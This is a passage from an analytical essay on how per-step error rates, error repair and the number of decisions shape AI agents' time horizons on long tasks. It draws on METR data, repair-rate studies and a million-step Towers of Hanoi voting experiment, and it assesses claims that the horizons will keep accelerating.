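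The value of $a$ is uncertain too. Step counts from computer use suggest about 0.6, if the number of decisions grows in the same way as the number of logged steps. Repeated runs of METR's tasks point in the other direction.

Quadrupling an agent's error rate on every decision lowers its success rate on a task from $p$ to about $p^4$, which is also the chance that four independent runs of the original agent all succeed. So we can estimate how four times as many errors would affect the horizon by finding the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. If every human minute carried the same risk of error, this length would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. But Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on METR's data.

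Each doubling of the error rate would then shorten the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. If the same holds for improvements, halving the error rate would lengthen the horizon by only the same factor, as an exponent of 1.6 would imply.

Differences between tasks of the same length could explain this. If GPT-5's success rates are 97%, 50% and 3%, as assumed earlier, halving its error rate per step would raise its average success rate from 50% to 62%, compared with 71% if all the tasks were alike. It would still fail most of the tasks that it now nearly always fails.

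Zhao warns that runs launched together may agree for unrelated reasons, such as shared infrastructure, which would exaggerate the effect. Comparing runs from different batches still suggested an exponent above 1 for five frontier models on METR's older suite. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A forecaster who assumes that halving the error rate doubles the horizon could therefore overestimate or underestimate the horizon.

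### Agents that face fewer decisions

The number of decisions varies between models. In METR's transcripts, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes wrote a Python script by appending each line to the file with a separate command. On the same task, o1-preview consistently edited files efficiently.

Suppose two agents each write a 20-line script, and every command they use has a 1% chance of a fatal slip in quoting or indentation. An agent that writes one line per command avoids such slips 82% of the time, while an equally reliable agent that writes the whole file with one command avoids them 99% of the time. Both agents must make the same choices about what the code should do, so using fewer commands removes only some of the risk.

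METR ran GPT-4o and o1-preview in different scaffolds, so a lower error rate per logged step could come partly from the scaffold. The scaffold for the later o1 built some error correction into each step by having the model propose six possible actions, scoring each one twice, and carrying out the one with the best average score.

Current models also differ in how many actions they take on the same tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the number of tool calls differs fourfold between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

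An agent can also avoid risky decisions by looking something up. In one of METR's hacking tasks, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command for identifying the encoding. An agent that learned to use this command would make fewer guesses, even if each guess were as likely to be wrong as before.

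### Errors that agents repair

The compounding formula treats every error as final. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of the errors that would otherwise sink the attempt, only the remaining errors count:

$$T_{50} \approx \left(\frac{\ln 2}{c\,\varepsilon\,(1-r)}\right)^{1/a}$$

An agent that gets 1% of its decisions wrong and repairs none of these errors has an even chance of making 69 decisions without leaving an error unrepaired. If it repairs half of its errors, that number rises to 138, and if it repairs nine out of ten, to 693. Its first-try accuracy is 99% in all three cases.

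METR's early transcripts suggest that later models were better at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating failed actions, but only two of o1's 32. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

They also describe two attempts at a debugging task. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never managed to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, then caused indentation errors and duplicated some of the code while trying to correct it, but eventually recovered by rewriting the whole file.

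Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, provide more recent figures. Two AI models labelled the errors in agents' runs on web and desktop tasks, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as repaired if the agent resolved it without outside help. Their counts for the desktop tasks make it possible to separate errors from repairs:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
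|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 | 343 |
| Errors per run | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Share of errors repaired | 45.6% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Unrepaired errors per run fell by a factor of three between the two Claude models. Errors per run fell by a factor of 1.9 and the share left unrepaired fell by a factor of 1.6, so better repair accounts for roughly two-fifths of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The fall in errors per run could come from fewer decisions or from a lower error rate per decision. Kimi K2.5 had slightly fewer unrepaired errors per run than Sonnet 4.5 because it made fewer errors, though it repaired a smaller share of them.

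The improvement in repair doesn't seem to come from easier tasks. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. But the labelled errors only approximate the fatal errors in the formula, since across the runs with errors, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every labelled error and 20.6% when they repaired none.

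Agents also repair errors in many successful runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examines successes on 36 tasks under four training settings. In 39% to 44% of those successes, the agent made an error, diagnosed it and fixed it. The setting with the longest training horizon produced 27 more successes than the one with the shortest, and 15 of those 27 involved a repair.

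### Repair depends on the task

How many of its mistakes an agent fixes depends partly on whether something reveals them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs and marked the first mistake in each run that had one. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of those runs with a mistake. This measure is stricter than Duan and colleagues' because the agent has to solve the whole task, not just fix the immediate problem.

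In software engineering, agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less help from the environment in finding and checking a fix. An agent with the same error rate per decision could therefore have a much longer time horizon on tasks with good tests.

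METR's tasks are forgiving in another way. Kwa and colleagues say that a single mistake is heavily penalized in very few of them, partly because it would cost more to time people on tasks where it was. A horizon measured on these tasks therefore includes the benefit of being able to recover from mistakes, which an agent may not be able to do elsewhere.

Errors that produce no warning are harder to fix. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after long trial and error. They were worse at remembering details without a reminder. For example, an agent might complete a long building job but leave out a small final step that had no progress counter.

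Agents don't always repair an error when there is evidence of it, either. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the agent's mistaken belief appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These percentages don't measure how often agents repair errors in general, because runs with a successful repair were less likely to fail and be included in the sample.

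Rahman and colleagues also found that repeated actions usually result from an earlier mistake. o1 might therefore have repeated actions less often than GPT-4 because it made fewer initial mistakes, repaired more of them, or both.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. One mistake may cause the next, but some runs may also contain many mistakes because the task is too hard for the agent. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the earlier steps while keeping the rest of the task the same.

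### When the steps are given

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond what was in the prompt.

In the simplest version, with one word per turn, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been at least 4.5% per step. The actual rate started near zero and rose as the task went on, so an estimate based on the length of task the model could complete would greatly overstate its error rate on the first step.

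To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Some models also did worse after 100 turns of correct answers, so the length of the history mattered too. The largest models were nearly perfect after a correct history but did worse after one with errors.

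The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most frontier models now reason this way, so the original result may have little bearing on them. It does show that an error rate can change during a task, and that changing how a model works can alter the pattern.

Asking models to recheck their totals was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 models that were already reasoning gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

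In a version where the models received all the words at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If a person took five seconds per step, 2,176 steps would take about three hours, but GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's software tasks is 25 minutes. The difference is at least partly due to what the addition task leaves out, such as deciding what to do and finding the necessary information.

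Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. In real work, an agent's plan can change both how many actions it takes and how accurate each one is. Two agents given the same assignment might therefore make different numbers of decisions, which can't happen when the experimenter supplies the steps.

### A million moves without an error

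*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that repairing errors can let models complete much longer tasks when the steps are known. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

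Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each move. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more likely to be wrong.

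The effect of voting is easy to calculate if there is only one plausible wrong answer and the votes are independent. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that the right answer gets $k$ votes ahead first is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the reported error rate for short answers. Without voting, its chance of completing the puzzle is effectively zero. With a required lead of two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three, it is 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

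The model's first-try accuracy stayed the same throughout, but the error rate of the whole system changed. It therefore matters whether "errors per step" refers to the model's first answer or to what the system finally does. A time horizon measures the result of the whole system.

The experiment also shows that a task's human time may not reflect its number of steps. A person making one move per second would need 291 hours to solve the puzzle. But Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve it, and a skilled programmer could write one in minutes. Under METR's usual rules, which give people and agents similar tools, this million-step task could have a human time of a few minutes.

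Voting works less well when nobody has specified the steps. The right answer has to be more common than any wrong one. If an agent working on munge_data chose the right rule for incomplete records only 40% of the time and the same wrong rule 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead would lower its success rate to 23%. The agent's answers would also have to be compared, and two correct scripts are rarely identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether answers are equivalent, but that model could also make errors.

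Somebody also has to divide the task into steps. The Towers of Hanoi experiment supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step. Meyerson and colleagues have promising early results from a system that decides for itself how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. They leave open whether important problems can always be divided into steps, and whether a system could find the right division at an acceptable cost. An unwritten rule in a codebase is particularly difficult to handle, because no step will check it if the agent doesn't know it exists.

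### What survives of accelerating returns

Sinha and colleagues are still right on their main point that small gains on short tasks can produce large gains on long ones. This holds whether an agent makes fewer errors, repairs more of them or finds a route with fewer decisions. The size of the effect is much less certain, since halving the unrepaired errors might make the horizon 1.5 times longer or three times longer.

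A longer time horizon doesn't establish that agents make fewer errors per step, let alone that the error rate has fallen by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work on long tasks, treats independent errors at each step as a useful null model rather than an established law. It concludes that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

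Proponents can reasonably reply that the trend in horizons has been observed, whatever its cause. In its January note, METR is more confident in the slope of the long-run trend than in the horizon of any one model. Horizons have grown for years while developers changed their models, training methods and scaffolds. Someone can extend the trend without knowing how much each change contributed or how many steps a task takes.

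This is a strong defence of extrapolating the trend, at least for a few more doublings. But the forecast then depends on the record of past growth, and the compounding formula adds no independent support. The causes still affect how long the growth can last. An agent that already writes a file with one command can't save many more commands on that part of the job. If one in ten fatal errors leaves no sign that an agent could detect, repairing the other nine can reduce unrepaired errors by at most a factor of ten. Kwa and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents may have given horizons a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025.

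The observed trend also gives little support to the stronger claim that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. METR accepts that there is a good argument for this in the long run, because an artificial general intelligence that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon. In the compounding formula, however, the horizon stays finite as long as longer tasks keep adding decisions and each decision carries some minimum risk of an unrepaired error. Cutting that risk from 1% to 0.1% would make the horizon much longer but still finite.

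METR says there is little data on how far growth in time horizons will depart from an exponential. It gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding. Changing one assumption in that model, about how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.
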